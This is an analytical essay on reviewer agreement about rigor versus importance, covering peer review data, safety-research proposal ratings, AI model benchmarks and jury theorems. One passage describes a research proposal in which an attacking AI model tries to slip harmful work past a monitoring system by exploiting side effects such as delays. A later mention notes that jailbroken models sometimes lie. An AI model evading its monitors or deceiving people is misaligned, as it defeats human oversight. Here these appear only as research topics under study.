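Some institutions now ask reviewers to judge rigor and importance separately. Since January 2025, reviewers of most NIH grant applications have given one score for the importance of the research and another for its rigor and feasibility. They rate the applicants' expertise and resources only as sufficient or not. The journal *eLife* publishes an assessment with each paper it reviews, rating the paper's significance from "useful" to "landmark" and the strength of its evidence from "inadequate" to "exceptional".

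The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) tried something similar at its 2023 conference, replacing the overall recommendation with scores for soundness and excitement. According to its peer review report (ACL, 2023), the organisers wanted to accept every sound paper somewhere and keep the main conference for the most exciting ones. They hoped that soundness scores would be less noisy because the criteria were more specific and objective. On the review form, they told reviewers to ignore novelty and excitement when judging soundness.

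The new scores were no more consistent than the old one. ACL reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.3 for both soundness and excitement, similar to that for overall recommendations at other recent conferences in the field. Reviewers gave identical or similar scores considerably more often for soundness than for excitement, but soundness had only five possible scores, while excitement had nine. Reviewers choosing scores at random would match on 20% of papers for soundness and 11% for excitement. Alpha is the fairer comparison because it corrects for chance agreement.

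Differences in how harshly reviewers score can hide agreement about which papers are better. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) accounts for this using data from a large machine learning conference, where reviewers scored quality, novelty, impact and clarity separately. The analysis takes two reviewers who both read the same two papers and checks whether they scored the same paper higher, so a harsh reviewer can still agree perfectly with a generous one. According to *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), reviewers disagreed in 25% to 30% of these comparisons across the four criteria, excluding ties, compared with the 50% that guessing would produce. The disagreement rates for quality and impact therefore differed by at most five percentage points.

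The best evidence for the common assumption comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate papers, mostly in economics and social science. Evaluators estimate what percentage of serious recent work in the same area a paper surpasses, so they at least have a stated benchmark. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha from Reinstein, based on 49 papers, and later rank correlations between evaluators from Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask the Model*:

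| | Alpha, 2025 | Correlation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Claims and evidence | | 0.40 |
| Logic and communication | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Evaluators agreed more about methods and evidence than about either measure of importance. They agreed less about logic and communication, which covers both whether the logical steps are correct and whether the paper is easy to follow. The samples are small. The overall rating in 2026 had a correlation of 0.43 across 37 papers, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.66. With intervals that wide, the gap between 0.40 and 0.13 could be due to chance. The later figures don't independently confirm the earlier ones because many of the papers are the same.

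Taken with the journal and conference data, this suggests that experts agree slightly more about rigor than about importance in some fields, and almost no more in others. Even much greater agreement about rigor might not make final verdicts more consistent if those verdicts depend more on importance. ICLR, another machine learning conference, asks reviewers to score soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and to give an overall rating. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) found that the overall rating correlates most strongly with contribution, followed by soundness.

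The assumption that experts agree more about rigor than about importance may be more plausible after they have discussed a paper. The organisers of the ACL conference encouraged authors to concentrate on soundness in their replies to reviewers, because a reasonable argument about it is possible. An author can point to a control experiment that a reviewer overlooked, but probably can't change the reviewer's research tastes. Scores from NIPS 2016 suggest that such arguments rarely change much. Reviewers there revised only 1,193 of 12,154 reviews after the authors had replied, and the average score moved by less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. But for 842 papers, no reviewer joined the discussion, so this was a poor test of what a serious discussion could achieve.

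### Whether mathematicians agree about proofs

Discussion should work best in mathematics. *Measuring the Agreement of Mathematical Peer Reviewers* (Löwe, 2022) describes the common belief that mathematicians may disagree at first about whether a proof is correct, but will agree if they put in enough effort. The usual argument is that every correct proof corresponds to a formal derivation, a series of steps so small that anyone can check them. Leibniz hoped that philosophers would one day settle their disputes in the same way, by calculating. The London Mathematical Society told a British parliamentary committee that there is "no room for disagreement" about whether a mathematical argument is correct.

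Actual refereeing is less thorough. The mathematician Melvyn Nathanson complained in 2008 that many referees read the introduction, glance at the proofs and recommend publication if everything seems fine. When Löwe and two colleagues surveyed mathematics editors, only half thought a referee should check all the proofs in detail.

Some researchers also doubt that mathematicians share a standard for proofs. Löwe cites experiments by Matthew Inglis and colleagues, whose 2013 paper is about mathematicians' different standards for evaluating elementary proofs. Two mathematicians may understand an argument equally well and disagree about whether it leaves out too much to count as a proof. They could probably reach agreement by filling in the missing steps, so their disagreement is stronger evidence against immediate agreement than against eventual agreement.

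Löwe and his colleagues found higher agreement among referees, measured by Cohen's kappa, at conferences in mathematics and theoretical computer science than other researchers had found in clinical neuroscience and information science. But Löwe argues that we cannot use kappa to judge whether mathematicians are exceptionally good at recognising correct proofs, because referees also have to decide whether a result is new and interesting.

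His model has three probabilities: that a paper contains a fatal error (*e*), that a referee can detect such an error (*m*), and that a referee who has found no error recommends acceptance (*p*). Referees who find an error always reject, and they never see errors that aren't there. If their decisions about the remaining papers are independent, Löwe's formula for kappa simplifies to:

$$\kappa = \frac{m^2\,p\,e\,(1-e)}{(1-me)(1-p+mpe)}$$

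Suppose that 20 of 100 papers contain a fatal error, and that both referees detect every error and reject those 20. If each referee independently accepts half of the 80 correct papers according to taste, they will both accept 20, both reject 20 and split on 40. They agree on 60% of all papers, while chance agreement is 52%, so kappa is only 0.17. This is lower than the kappas of many of the journals Thelwall and Hołyst list, even though both referees judge correctness perfectly.

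A high kappa can be just as misleading. Löwe also considers referees with shared tastes, who agree on 90% of papers in which neither finds an error. Kappa is then 0.83 if they detect every error and 0.77 if they detect only one in ten. The higher values in mathematics could therefore come from agreement about what is interesting. They also don't show whether referees who miss errors are unable to find them or don't take the time.

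The same problem would affect a study of overall verdicts at philosophy journals. Separate scores for each criterion, as at *SciPost Physics*, avoid part of this problem, but they don't show whether a reviewer checked the argument or assumed it was fine.

Machine-checked proofs are the extreme case. OpenAI's refutation of ETH came with a proof in Lean, so nobody has to survey complexity theorists to find out whether it is correct. People still need to check that the formal statement matches what they mean by ETH, but that is much less work than checking the proof. Lean doesn't help settle how important the result is, which still depends on what people want it for.

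If every submission came with such a proof, *e* would be zero in Löwe's model, and so would kappa, however skilled the referees were. Real referees share some tastes, so they would still agree more often than chance, but only about novelty, importance and presentation, because there would be no errors to find.

### A benchmark built from agreement

Experimental research has no equivalent of Lean, so testing AI models' judgment of rigor requires labels from human experts. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is such a test, built from ICLR reviews. It tests whether a model can tell, before anyone runs an experiment, if the experiment's design could properly test the hypothesis. This is close to rigor, since an experiment can be well designed even if its hypothesis is false.

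They began with 35,209 submissions from 2022 to 2026 and selected the clearest cases:

1. They kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar scores for soundness.
2. They labelled a paper "high" if its average soundness score was at least 3 out of 4, and "low" if it was 2 or less. They dropped everything in between.
3. They used an AI model to extract each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan without the results, and discarded extractions that did not match the paper well enough.

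This left 1,099 proposals, about 3% of the submissions. A paper could drop out because its reviewers disagreed, were unsure, or agreed that it was middling, so the benchmark can't measure how often ICLR reviewers agree about soundness.

A filter for agreement also keeps papers whose reviewers agreed by chance. If three reviewers each give a 3 half the time, whatever the paper, they will all give a 3 to one paper in eight, and the result would look like expert consensus.

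The original reviewers had read whole papers, including the results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals, with one researcher for each. The percentages they report for the AI models imply the following overlap between the two sets of labels:

| | Researcher: sound | Researcher: unsound |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR label: high | 69 | 50 |
| ICLR label: low | 17 | 191 |

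The labels match on 260 proposals, or 80%, which gives a kappa of 0.53. We would expect less agreement on ordinary submissions, because the original reviewers had already agreed with one another on these. Even so, the researchers rejected 42% of the proposals that the reviewers had considered sound. The reviewers may have trusted a doubtful design more because the results were good, or they may have relied on details that the extracted plan left out. The researchers may also have been stricter. Only one researcher saw each proposal, so we can't tell how often the researchers would have agreed with one another.

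Ho and colleagues then tested 12 AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. With a standard prompt, the models approved an average of 74% of the proposals labeled low. When instructed to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 20% of these, but they also rejected most of the good proposals. Gross errors were much easier for them to detect. GPT-5.4 approved 77% of a set of 100 good proposals, but only 1% after the researchers altered them so that the experiments plainly did not fit the hypothesis.

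People are probably better at spotting gross errors too. Boudreau concludes from experiments that peer review filters out unacceptable work more reliably than it ranks good work. Ho and colleagues made their labels more trustworthy by removing the middling and disputed papers, but those are the cases in which a funder or developer most needs help. Their clear labels don't show that soundness is easier to agree about than importance, because the same filter, applied to ICLR's scores for contribution, would also leave papers on which the reviewers agreed.

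## Agreement on importance: how safety researchers compare proposals

Funders choose between research proposals before anyone has results, so they must guess what each project would achieve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected judgments of this kind from AI safety researchers. One of the proposals was about systems that monitor AI models. Developers test such a system by having an attacking model try to slip harmful work past it, and they usually tell the attacker how the system works. A model that has worked inside the system may also have noticed side effects, such as delays. The project would test whether these side effects help it attack.

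A researcher's opinion of this project depends partly on her values and on what she expects to happen. If she worries mostly about criminals misusing today's models, she will care less about models that attack their own monitors. If she thinks future models will rarely try to evade monitoring, or will learn nothing useful from delays, the project's results won't change what developers should do. She also has to consider tractability, which is how likely the project is to succeed with the people and money available. The project is weak here because a real attacker would pick up clues gradually, while the experimenters would mostly give the model a batch of old records. Finally, she has to weigh all these factors along with others, such as novelty.

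Importance in the strict sense assumes that the work turns out right, so it covers values and expectations but not tractability. A funder has to consider both importance and tractability, and a small difference in either can reverse her ranking. Suppose a safe project has an 80% chance of producing a result worth 3 units, and a risky one has a 20% chance of a result worth 10. Their expected values are 2.4 and 2.0, so she prefers the safe one. A colleague who gives the risky project a 30% chance calculates its expected value as 3.0 and prefers it. The two share the same values and agree about what each result would be worth, but they would fund different projects because their estimates of the risky project's chances differ by ten percentage points, and neither can check those estimates.

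### Shared criteria, different applications

Carole Lee, who surveyed philosophy editors with Schunn, thinks many disagreements between reviewers are reasonable. Her paper *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2012) responds to researchers who treat peer review as a psychological test. It is a bad test by their standards. The reliability of a single score is above 0.9 for intelligence tests, about 0.6 for essay marking and about 0.2 for the Rorschach inkblot test. For grant reviews at the US National Science Foundation, it ranged from 0.25 in chemical dynamics to 0.37 in economics. Some of these researchers say reviewers should reach 0.8.

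Lee objects that this standard assumes each submission has a single underlying quality that reviewers are trying to detect. She draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, who observed that two scientists can agree that a good theory must be accurate and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because they differ on which phenomena a theory most needs to get right. Similarly, two reviewers can agree that research should be significant and novel but look for these qualities in different features of a paper.

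The difference is easiest to see between disciplines. In medicine, interest in novelty means preferring trials in which a new treatment beats the standard one, while in the social and behavioural sciences it means preferring new effects to replications. Lee argues that experts in the same discipline can also differ in this way, citing a study of more than 400 reviews of 153 manuscripts submitted to American psychology journals. Two reviewers of the same manuscript rarely made the same criticism or contradicted each other. They mostly wrote about different things. This could be because they had different ideas about what matters, or because each noticed only some of a manuscript's many flaws.

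Lee argues that reviewers from rival camps can reasonably disagree about a paper's significance during a scientific revolution, when each competing theory has its own successes and failures and scientists have no agreed way to decide which of these matter most. She thinks it is unclear whether reviewers can reasonably disagree in this way during calmer periods, which Kuhn called normal science, and she recommends that philosophers study actual reviews to find out. AI safety seems closer to a scientific revolution. Researchers disagree about which failures to expect from future systems, and much of the evidence that would settle the matter doesn't exist yet.

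Even reasonable disagreement is a problem for applicants, because whether a proposal is funded depends on who happens to read it. Lee cites a study in which a new panel of experts would have reversed the National Science Foundation's decision on about a quarter of proposals. She notes that a field can reduce this effect by giving people several chances. Philosophy and psychology have many prestigious journals, so an author rejected by one can try another. By the same reasoning, safety researchers are better off with several independent funders than with one large one.

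### How ten researchers judged 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues wanted to test whether AI models can judge safety research, as they would need to if developers are to automate that research. They began with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on an empirical safety project. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out questions that might have prompted these proposals, and added some questions of their own. The model then wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of selection, mostly by the model, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions.

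Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each set of three, giving each proposal three scores from 1 to 5:

- The high-level score was for the problem, the research question and the planned result.
- The approach score was for the methods.
- The overall score ran from 1, for a typical idea from a language model, to 5, for an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher.

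The researchers also rated their confidence about each set as weak, medium or strong. The instructions were to treat the overall score as roughly the average of the other two, unless one mattered more in that area of research. They had about six minutes per proposal. The four researchers then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed a set for about twelve minutes before its members revised their scores.

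The high-level score is the closest of the three to importance, and the approach score is the closest to rigor. Comparing agreement on the two would directly test whether safety researchers agree more about rigor than about importance, but Baig and colleagues report agreement only for the overall score, even in their appendices. The figures below therefore describe a judgment that mixes importance with tractability, novelty and the quality of the methods. Safety researchers can request the ratings, so somebody could still make the comparison.

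### Discussion and confidence

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by taking each researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question and checking whether the two researchers in the other pair shared it. This is a stricter test than comparing people who have just talked to each other, as in the second round of ratings for LMCA, because a researcher who gives way to her discussion partner doesn't move closer to the other pair by doing so.

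| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion | After discussion, scores at least two points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% | 52% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% | 45% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% | 83% |
| All | 53% | 49% | |

The researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, neither clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for strong-confidence judgments made after discussion, at 68% (a kappa of 0.36).

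Judges may have some skill despite these figures. Two judges who each independently pick the better proposal 62% of the time will agree on 53% of pairs, and two who each pick it 80% of the time will agree on 68%. However, agreement alone can't show that either proposal was better.

The 68% figure is also uncertain. It comes from 58 comparisons, so the margin of error is at least 12 percentage points either way. One researcher's preferences account for 30 of the 58. These agreed with others' preferences 62% of the time, hardly more than the 59% for all of that researcher's preferences before discussion. Three of the ten researchers contributed nothing to the figure because they had no strong-confidence preferences after discussion.

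Discussion may have helped by correcting mistakes, or by showing some researchers that they had less reason for confidence than they thought, so that their shakier judgments dropped out of the strong-confidence group. Baig and colleagues ruled out a simpler explanation, that a second opinion cancels some of the noise in the first. They took the strong-confidence judgments from before the discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with her partner's. Agreement was 57%, compared with 59% without averaging.

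Range restriction may partly explain the low agreement. The researchers saw only three of the 80 proposals the model wrote for each question, and 72% of their overall scores were a 2 or a 3. But Claude Opus 4.6, which did most of the selecting, later matched the researchers' preferences only 45% of the time, so it may have removed much less of the variation the researchers cared about than a human editor would have.

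When judges agree this little, comparisons based on their preferences can be uninformative. In a separate exercise without discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues asked researchers to choose between AI-written proposals and paraphrased human ones. Each kind won about half the time, but the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. Random choices could have produced the same result, so it doesn't show that the AI proposals were as good as the human ones.

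### Why 77% describes a filtered set

Baig and colleagues built their test for AI models from the judgments that seemed most reliable. They kept a pair of proposals only if it met three conditions:

1. One researcher had strong confidence, after discussion, in her scores for both proposals.
2. Her overall scores for the two differed by at least two points.
3. Neither proposal appeared in more than ten pairs.

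The 135 proposals form 9,045 possible pairs, of which 92 are in the final test. The two proposals in a pair could be answers to different questions. The researcher's preference serves as the correct answer for each pair.

They then estimated how often other researchers would give the same answer. For many pairs, nobody else suitable had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal at random from the researchers who had not discussed it with the first researcher, and checked which score was higher. This produced a preference on 85 pairs, and it matched the first researcher's 77% of the time. On a more conventional measure, which uses only pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%, but this covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

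The 77% and 83% figures apply when somebody has discussed two proposals, feels sure about both and sees a large difference between them. They do not mean that safety researchers agree about that share of all proposals. A funder who has money for one more project is more likely to be choosing between two proposals she scored the same. *SoundnessBench*, the test of AI models' judgment of experimental designs, has the same limitation.

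Ho and colleagues filtered for papers whose reviewers had agreed, whereas Baig and colleagues selected pairs by one researcher's scores, so the others were free to disagree. On 16 of the 92 pairs, most of the comparisons with the others' scores went against the label. Even so, 77% may overstate agreement somewhat. Baig and colleagues used the same data to show that strong confidence and a large gap in scores go with higher agreement, and the effect could be smaller in new data. They also left out another 24 questions, for which they had generated the proposals differently, because agreement on them was much lower.

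The result also depends heavily on a few people and proposals. Two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels, and four proposals appear ten times each. Without those four proposals, 52 pairs remain and estimated agreement falls to about 70%.

### Which disagreements more reading could cure

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions to find out why researchers had disagreed. They had an AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, summarise 129 disagreements and sort them by main cause:

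| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise or how future AIs will behave | 23% |
| Different views of a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty, or of how to combine them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposals answered the question | 5% |
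| Other | 19% |

About a quarter of the disagreements came from misreadings, which more careful reading could have prevented, or from gaps in knowledge of earlier work, which wider reading could have filled. Clearer writing might have prevented another 6%. These shares are approximate because a model sorted the disagreements and the table lists only one main cause for each.

The two largest causes, which account for 44%, are harder to remove. Evidence could settle some of the differences in expectations, but getting it often requires doing the proposed project. If two researchers disagree about whether a method for detecting deception will work on new models, they may have to fund the project to find out who is right. Predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet may take even longer to check.

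No experiment can show how much weight a researcher should give to novelty compared with tractability. A funder can reduce disagreement caused by different weightings by telling all reviewers which weights to use. This would make their scores more consistent, but no more valid if the funder had chosen the wrong weights.

These causes combined in a discussion between two researchers comparing proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. One preferred a project to check whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces in a model's behaviour. She thought it was a simple first step that others could build on, and she had not seen any papers about it. Her partner considered it unoriginal and preferred another project, citing research that found jailbroken models sometimes lie. After talking, she gave the two projects equal scores but still ranked hers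 slightly ahead, while her partner's ranking did not change. They had exchanged information about earlier work and understood each other's reasons, but they still disagreed about how much originality mattered.

The people who rated philosophical critiques for LMCA showed a different pattern, with far more trouble over interpretation than over differing intuitions. Perhaps this is because a rater of critiques only has to decide how an argument affects a stated position, while a researcher comparing projects also has to forecast results. The same difference may explain why physicists, who were reviewing finished papers, agreed about significance almost as well as about validity.

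Differences in ultimate values hardly appear in the table, and the study's design made them unlikely. All ten researchers came through two organisations, the research centre Constellation and the fellowship programme MATS. The instructions also gave them the common goal of making the arrival of very powerful AI go well. A panel that included people who care mostly about privacy, jobs or present-day discrimination would probably have disagreed more.

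### How AI models did on the same pairs

Baig and colleagues tested 19 AI models on the 92 pairs. The best, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5, which topped the Conceptual Reasoning Index in August, got 51%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came last with 41%. With so few pairs, every score except Fable 5's is within the range expected from guessing, and even 60% is about what the luckiest of 19 guessers would get. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is one reason to think its score wasn't all luck.

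Newer models did not necessarily do better. The three versions of GPT-5.6 came out a month after Fable 5, and each scored 48%.

Some of the models' errors arose because they often ignored one instruction. It told both judges and models not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals did so well enough. Fable 5 was right on 69% of pairs from different questions but only 31% of pairs that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the accuracy of five leading models on same-question pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points. Many models also changed their answers depending on which proposal came first.

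The models and researchers also seem to weigh the parts of the judgment differently. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel, and correlated the answers with both sets of preferences:

| Model's rating of | Correlation with the model's own preferences | Correlation with the researchers' preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.56 to 0.83 | 0.07 to 0.23 |
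| Tractability | −0.44 to −0.28 | −0.42 to −0.29 |
| Novelty | −0.22 to 0.12 | 0.36 to 0.51 |

The models preferred proposals they rated as important and gave almost no weight to novelty. The researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as novel. Either the researchers cared more about novelty than about importance, or they disagreed with the models about which proposals were important. We can't tell which, because the researchers did not rate these qualities separately. Both groups tended to favour the less tractable proposal, probably because ambitious projects are harder to finish.

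The comparison between models and people is also somewhat unequal, because the researchers' 77% comes from scores they gave after talking to a colleague, whereas each model judged alone. Before discussion, researchers' strong-confidence judgments with a gap of at least two points matched other researchers' scores only 59% of the time on pairs from different questions. Those are not the same pairs as in the final test, but the figure suggests that a researcher working alone might not be far ahead of the best model.

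Models do much better when they can check their judgment against experimental results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate AI agent did the programming. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, meaning it could reach the same score with less than half the computing power for experiments. Choosing experiments for a given problem is closer to what the approach score covers. Sherburn did not test whether models can choose the problem.

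### Editors and management research

People in fields other than AI safety also have difficulty agreeing about untested ideas. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) reduced 120 recent articles from management journals to short pitches. Each pitch gave the research question and theoretical framing but left out the methods and results, so readers had little besides the idea to judge. The articles came equally from four tiers of journals, and 48 editors and editorial board members tried to identify each pitch's tier.

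The majority vote was right for 41.6% of the pitches, excluding ties, compared with 25% for guessing. Eleven AI models averaged 31.1%. Individual judges hardly agreed with one another. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, was between 0.03 and 0.05 for the panels of editors and junior researchers. The safety researchers' 53% agreement before discussion corresponds to a similar kappa of 0.06, although the tasks were different.

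A majority can be right more often than chance even when its members barely agree, because independent errors partly cancel. But a journal's tier measures prestige, and editors presumably accepted the original articles partly for methods and results that the pitches left out. So a panel that judged the importance of every question perfectly could still have put many pitches in the wrong tier.

The pitches contained more information about the tiers than the editors used. Gong and colleagues trained a small AI model on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their tiers, and it classified 59.2% of the 120 pitches correctly. The model may have learned which questions are important, or only which ones prestigious management journals tend to publish.

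## What agreement among experts shows about truth

Although the management editors barely agreed with one another, their majority verdicts were more accurate than guessing. The safety researchers agreed fairly well in their most confident judgments, but nobody knows whether the proposals they preferred were really better. Judges who agree are reliable, but their judgments of correctness are valid only if they tend to be right. Reliability can be calculated from two sets of scores, while checking validity also requires the right answers, which a low-consensus field lacks.

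Disagreement among experts limits how accurate their judgments can be. Suppose two experts answer the same yes-or-no questions and disagree on 40% of them. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so their average accuracy is at most 80%, even if both are right about everything else. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2022), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, make the same point about referees, whose agreement is low. High agreement does not show that experts are accurate, because two experts who agree on every question may be right or wrong about all of them.

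### What pooling removes

A funder who distrusts a single judge can average several. If one judge's scores have reliability *r* and the judges' errors are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* judges:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

The average score from five judges, each with a reliability of 0.40, has a reliability of 2.0 / 2.6, or about 0.77. With one judge, 0.4 of the variance comes from the papers and 0.6 from the judge. Averaging five judges leaves the 0.4 unchanged and divides the 0.6 by five, which gives 0.12. The total variance is then 0.52, and the papers account for 0.4 / 0.52 of it, or about 0.77.

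But the 0.4 is whatever the judges' scores have in common, which need not be quality. Suppose 0.3 of it is quality and 0.1 is a shared liking for fluent prose, and that fluency has nothing to do with quality. Adding judges then has this effect:

| Number of judges | Reliability of the average | Share of its variance due to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
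| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.75 |

A panel of unlimited size would be perfectly reliable, but a quarter of the variation in its scores would still reflect prose style. No one could detect this from the scores alone, because a panel with no shared bias would be just as reliable.

Very high agreement can even be a reason for suspicion. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) discusses the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which about 98% of voting US senators supported. Goodin and Estlund find it incredible that politicians are 98% likely to be right about almost anything. A better explanation is that the senators all relied on the same source, President Johnson's fabrications. Near-unanimity is less suspicious when people can check the matter independently, as chemists can with the boiling point of a liquid.

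### When a majority is likely to be right

The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, concerns a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters' errors are independent, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three and 84% of the time in a group of five.

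With enough voters, the majority is almost certain to be right even if each voter is only slightly more reliable than chance. Arvan and colleagues calculate that if voters are right 51% of the time, the majority in a group of 100 has about a 38% chance of being wrong, but in a group of 100,000 the chance is only about one in ten billion. The theorem also implies that if voters are right 49% of the time, the majority of a very large group is almost certainly wrong.

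The "competence" condition in jury theorems, which requires voters to beat chance, is about accuracy on the question, not skill. Smith (2024) stresses this difference in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*. Philosophers may have all the creativity and logical ability that excellent work requires and still be unlikely to reach the right answers, since a skilled philosopher can argue well for a false claim.

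### Smith's case that agreement is uninformative

Smith argues that agreement among philosophers often gives us no reason at all to believe what they agree on:

1. On many philosophical questions, we lack good reason to think that philosophers' average accuracy is above 50%.
2. If we lack good reason to think this about a group, its agreement on the question is uninformative.
3. So on many philosophical questions, agreement among philosophers is uninformative.

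She supports the first premise by citing myside bias, the tendency to find, produce and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty found the study that matched their own view more convincing. Later studies found that intelligent people were no less prone to this bias. Most of the participants were undergraduates, whose abilities vary less than the general population's, but several studies found zero correlation between intelligence and the bias.

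If philosophers mostly end an inquiry with the convictions they started with, their accuracy depends on whether those convictions were true. Perhaps most philosophers believed in an external world before they studied skepticism, and perhaps they were right. But we would already need to know the answers to find out how often philosophers start with true convictions.

Smith thinks agreement on narrow or abstract questions might be more informative, because few people have strong feelings about modal logic before they study it. But philosophers can become attached to abstract views early in their careers. G. A. Cohen noticed that most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the analytic-synthetic distinction, while most of those educated at Harvard did not. A conviction about a big question can also influence someone's answer to a small one. For example, a compatibilist may have had no opinion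 about some premise of the Consequence Argument until she saw that it supported incompatibilism.

One might object that scientists are presumably just as biased, so the argument would make their agreement worthless too. Smith answers that scientists can more often settle a question with data, and that philosophers disagree even about what counts as evidence. For example, supporters of phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, repeatedly revised their theory to fit new experiments, but chemists had abandoned it by the early 1800s.

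The phlogiston case suggests that agreement is most informative when people reach it against their own convictions. By the same reasoning, van Inwagen's praise for Lewis's paper is better evidence about the paper than a compatibilist's praise would be, because myside bias would have pushed van Inwagen toward a lower opinion of it.

### How far the argument goes

Myside bias makes people slower to change their minds but doesn't prevent it. Smith herself mentions Frank Jackson, who came to reject his own famous argument against physicalism. Suppose 200 philosophers start out evenly divided, and that over their careers 10% of those who are wrong change sides but only 5% of those who are right do. The split becomes 105 to 95 in favour of the correct view, although nearly everyone has kept the view they started with. In such a case the direction of the conversions would be better evidence of the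 truth than the size of the majority. The PhilPapers surveys can't provide this evidence, because the published changes are net figures, which don't show how many philosophers moved in each direction.

The second premise is also too strong. Goodin and Estlund use the jury theorem in reverse, to infer voters' accuracy from how they voted. If a large group splits 60 to 40 and its members are independent and equally accurate, each was either about 60% or about 40% likely to be right. If those two possibilities are equally plausible, we learn nothing from the vote about which answer is right, as Smith says. But someone who thinks it 70% likely that the voters beat chance should be 70% confident in the majority's answer. Agreement is completely uninformative only if we find the two possibilities equally plausible, and we can lack good reason to think a group accurate without finding them so.

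Smith is more optimistic about independence. She accepts that philosophers influence one another, but says that they rarely adopt a view just because a prominent colleague holds it, and that journals want original work. She may be too optimistic. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that votes can be correlated even if the voters never communicate, because shared evidence, concepts and methods affect them all. Cohen's observation about Oxford and Harvard looks like an example. A hundred philosophers who learned to accept a distinction in the same seminars provide much less evidence for it than a hundred who came to it separately.

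### The case for many reviewers

Arvan and colleagues use jury theorems to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that academics should replace journal refereeing with open reviewing. Authors would post their papers online, and anyone could publish a review with a score. Journals usually ignore reports that a paper received elsewhere. If three journals each reject a paper after two reports, a fourth journal will usually start again with two new referees and ignore the six earlier reports. If all reviews were public, the same amount of work would provide more reviews of each paper.

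One of their theorems is that if reviewers' scores for a paper vary independently around its true quality with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of *n* scores has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Going from three reviewers to five therefore cuts the variance of the average by 40%. The Spearman–Brown formula describes the same effect.

The theorem applies only if reviewers have some ability to recognise quality and share a rough standard for it. Arvan and colleagues argue that defenders of journals can't object to these assumptions, since refereeing would be pointless if they were false. That is a good reply to someone who trusts journals, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are true, which Arvan and colleagues leave open.

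They also define a paper's true quality as the average score that reviewers would give it. Adding reviewers will bring the estimate closer to that average, but if the whole field overrates fluent prose, fluency counts as quality under this definition. In a more detailed model, reviewers can misjudge a paper's features or value the wrong ones, but their errors average out to zero, so the model again excludes shared bias.

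These results conflict with Smith's conclusion less than they might seem to, because she asks whether philosophers' answers are true, while Arvan and colleagues ask whether papers are good. Philosophers might judge the quality of papers on free will accurately and still be poor judges of whether we have it.

Open reviewing makes independence harder because people can read earlier reviews before writing their own. Arvan and colleagues reply that some influence is harmless as long as each reviewer adds a little insight of her own. They also point to studies in which academics predicted whether published experiments would replicate. Prediction markets, where participants can see what others think, did at least as well as surveys, where they can't. This is encouraging, but a replication soon shows who was right, and most philosophical questions have no comparable test.

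Even reviewers who never read each other's reviews may have learned the same mistaken assumptions. Partly for this reason, Arvan and colleagues want to let outsiders review papers, and they would publish the experts' average score next to the average from all reviewers. Readers who saw a large gap between the two would know to look more closely, because it could mean either that a mob had manipulated the scores or that the experts shared a prejudice.

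### A limit on the wisdom of crowds

A deeper problem, described in *Jury Theorems*, is that the theorem's two conditions are almost never justified together. If shared evidence makes votes correlated, we can restore independence by considering only cases where that evidence is the same. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and most voters will be wrong.

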